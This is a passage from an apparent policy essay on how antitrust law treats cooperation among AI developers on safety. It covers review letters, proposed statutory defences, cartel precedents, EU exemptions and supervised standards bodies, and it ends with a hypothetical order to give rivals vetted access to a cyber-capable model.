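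A company can also ask the Justice Department for a review letter on a specific plan. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, object that such letters take months, too long to help during a live attack. The delay hardly matters for a joint testing programme that will run for years.

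Statutory protection would last longer and could bind private plaintiffs. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already puts many joint research contracts under the rule of reason and lets their members limit damages to actual losses. It does not protect agreements that restrict output, so Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that are temporary, open to review and triggered by specific dangers. He also favours copying the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives an antitrust exemption to companies that exchange information about cyber threats. That law also shows a weakness of the approach, because its long-term renewal has stalled in Congress, as ArcaMax reports.

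Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 to protect cooperation on AI security risks. The bill mainly targets distillation by Chinese companies. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Sen. Schiff's office describes an affirmative defence, which a company would have to prove in court, rather than a blanket exemption. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing beforehand, and the defence would not cover price-fixing or boycotts. The Attorney General could seek an injunction against abuse, according to Rep. Whitesides's office.

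Bob Latta, one of the House sponsors, had offered a wider text in June. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee) would also have exempted "coordinating strategies" to reduce security risks through delay. Such coordination is much closer to an agreed pause than to a warning about a new attack. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had earlier in the year secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. At the start of December, Congress was still working on that bill and it was unclear whether the exemption would survive.

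Officials have mostly been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads antitrust at the Justice Department, offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. Two Biden-era enforcers, Jonathan Kanter and Lina Khan, also see no need for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one a ruse. OpenAI has weakened the case for a waiver, at least for safety talks like those it is holding with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which its policy chief said did not need one (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*).

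Technical cooperation between competitors has turned into a cartel before. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology that cleans diesel exhaust. Competitors may lawfully hold technical meetings like theirs, but the companies used them to agree not to clean the exhaust better than the law required, even though they had the technology to do so. AI developers could similarly agree to run no more than a modest set of safety tests. Groups that cooperate on safety can also leave out other developers. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, through which leading developers share safety information, had six members, all large or very well-funded American companies.

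European law can accept some limits on output. Article 101 of the EU treaty bans anticompetitive agreements but exempts those whose benefits outweigh the harm, if consumers get a fair share and the restrictions are indispensable. In 1999 the European Commission allowed nearly all of Europe's washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models. It estimated that the benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. Developers could use similar reasoning to defend an agreement to pause a dangerous AI model, but the benefit would be much harder to measure than electricity savings. Companies now have to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify, although they can ask the Commission for informal guidance. The Commission's automatic exemption for joint research covers competitors only up to a combined market share of 25 per cent, which the leading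 developers would probably exceed. The Commission does not appear to have issued guidance on AI safety cooperation in 2026.

Guidance is probably enough for joint tests and incident reports, provided that the companies keep prices and release plans out of them. It is not enough for an agreed pause, because the antitrust risk and the temptation to protect profits are both greater. A public authority should order the pause or at least supervise it. American law already allows supervised agreements under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which Felstead mentions for future study. It lets the President sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

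### Common standards with open entry

A legal minimum standard for all companies would make many private agreements unnecessary. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) argues that voluntary codes fall short because the weakest participant can undermine them and nobody enforces them. It proposes a supervised process in which companies and civil society write the standards, market rewards for companies that exceed them, and continuing oversight with penalties. Companies would cooperate on the standards but not on prices, output or business plans.

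Brookings points to existing industry bodies of this type. FINRA regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and NERC writes standards to prevent blackouts under the supervision of the federal energy regulator. Brookings also cites the ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, which in 1978 lost a Supreme Court case over the code's ban on discussing fees. A code can therefore contain both useful safety rules and an illegal restraint on competition, which is a good reason for a public supervisor to approve each rule separately.

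In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a body like FINRA to vet AI models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A draft bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits twice a year and report critical incidents. CAISI would license the auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. NetChoice, a technology lobby, objects that audits could endanger entrepreneurs' trade secrets. Auditors can protect secrets, but they need to be independent of the companies that pay them. The FRONTIER Act would require the GAO, Congress's watchdog, to report on that independence every year.

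The minimum standard can still become a barrier to entry if established companies write the tests around their own systems. New companies need free access to the tests and a deadline for results, and a public fund could pay for their first assessment. The standard should also leave companies free to exceed it. In the diesel case, carmakers agreed not to compete on cleaning emissions beyond the legal minimum.

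### An order to share a cyber-capable model

Suppose an authority finds that a developer dominates the market for AI coding tools and has illegally refused to supply rivals. The developer's newest model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Three companies want access to it: an established security firm, a start-up with eight employees, and another frontier developer.

The authority would first have an independent institute compare the model with the best downloadable models on the same cyber tasks. If they perform equally well, the authority can order ordinary access on fair terms. If the model is about six months ahead, under tiered openness the developer would keep the weights and the order would cover only hosted access. The rival frontier developer could buy the service but could not train its own model on the answers. That limits the remedy's value to the rival, which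 has the resources to build a comparable model itself.

Vetting would then determine who gets the unrestricted version. The security firm can show a legitimate purpose and keep access logs. The start-up might fail a test designed for large companies, so the authority should let it work through a certified environment run by someone else. Both would also need protection from the developer, because their requests may reveal unrepaired flaws in their clients' networks. An outside monitor could read the logs and alert the developer only to suspected misuse. In an emergency, the developer could suspend an account at once but would have to justify this to the authority within, say, three days.

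A safety condition could give the makers of vulnerable software 90 days to repair it before either the rivals or the developer's own security product could use the capability. Given the six-month lead, the rivals would then have the capability for about three months before anyone could download an equivalent. If the developer put the capability into its own product on the first day, the rivals would get it on the same day.

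The companies could warn one another about attackers' methods and stolen accounts under guidance like that issued in 2014. They should not decide together when the head start ends, because each has a commercial interest in the date. Common standards would also cover the rivals' own models, so the order would not move customers from a tested product to an untested one.

The order would work less well if the developer sold the capability to nobody. Its refusal would then be easier to defend, but it might still use the model internally to repair its own software faster or speed up its research. Rivals would have no way of knowing, and the authority would need inspectors inside the company to find out.
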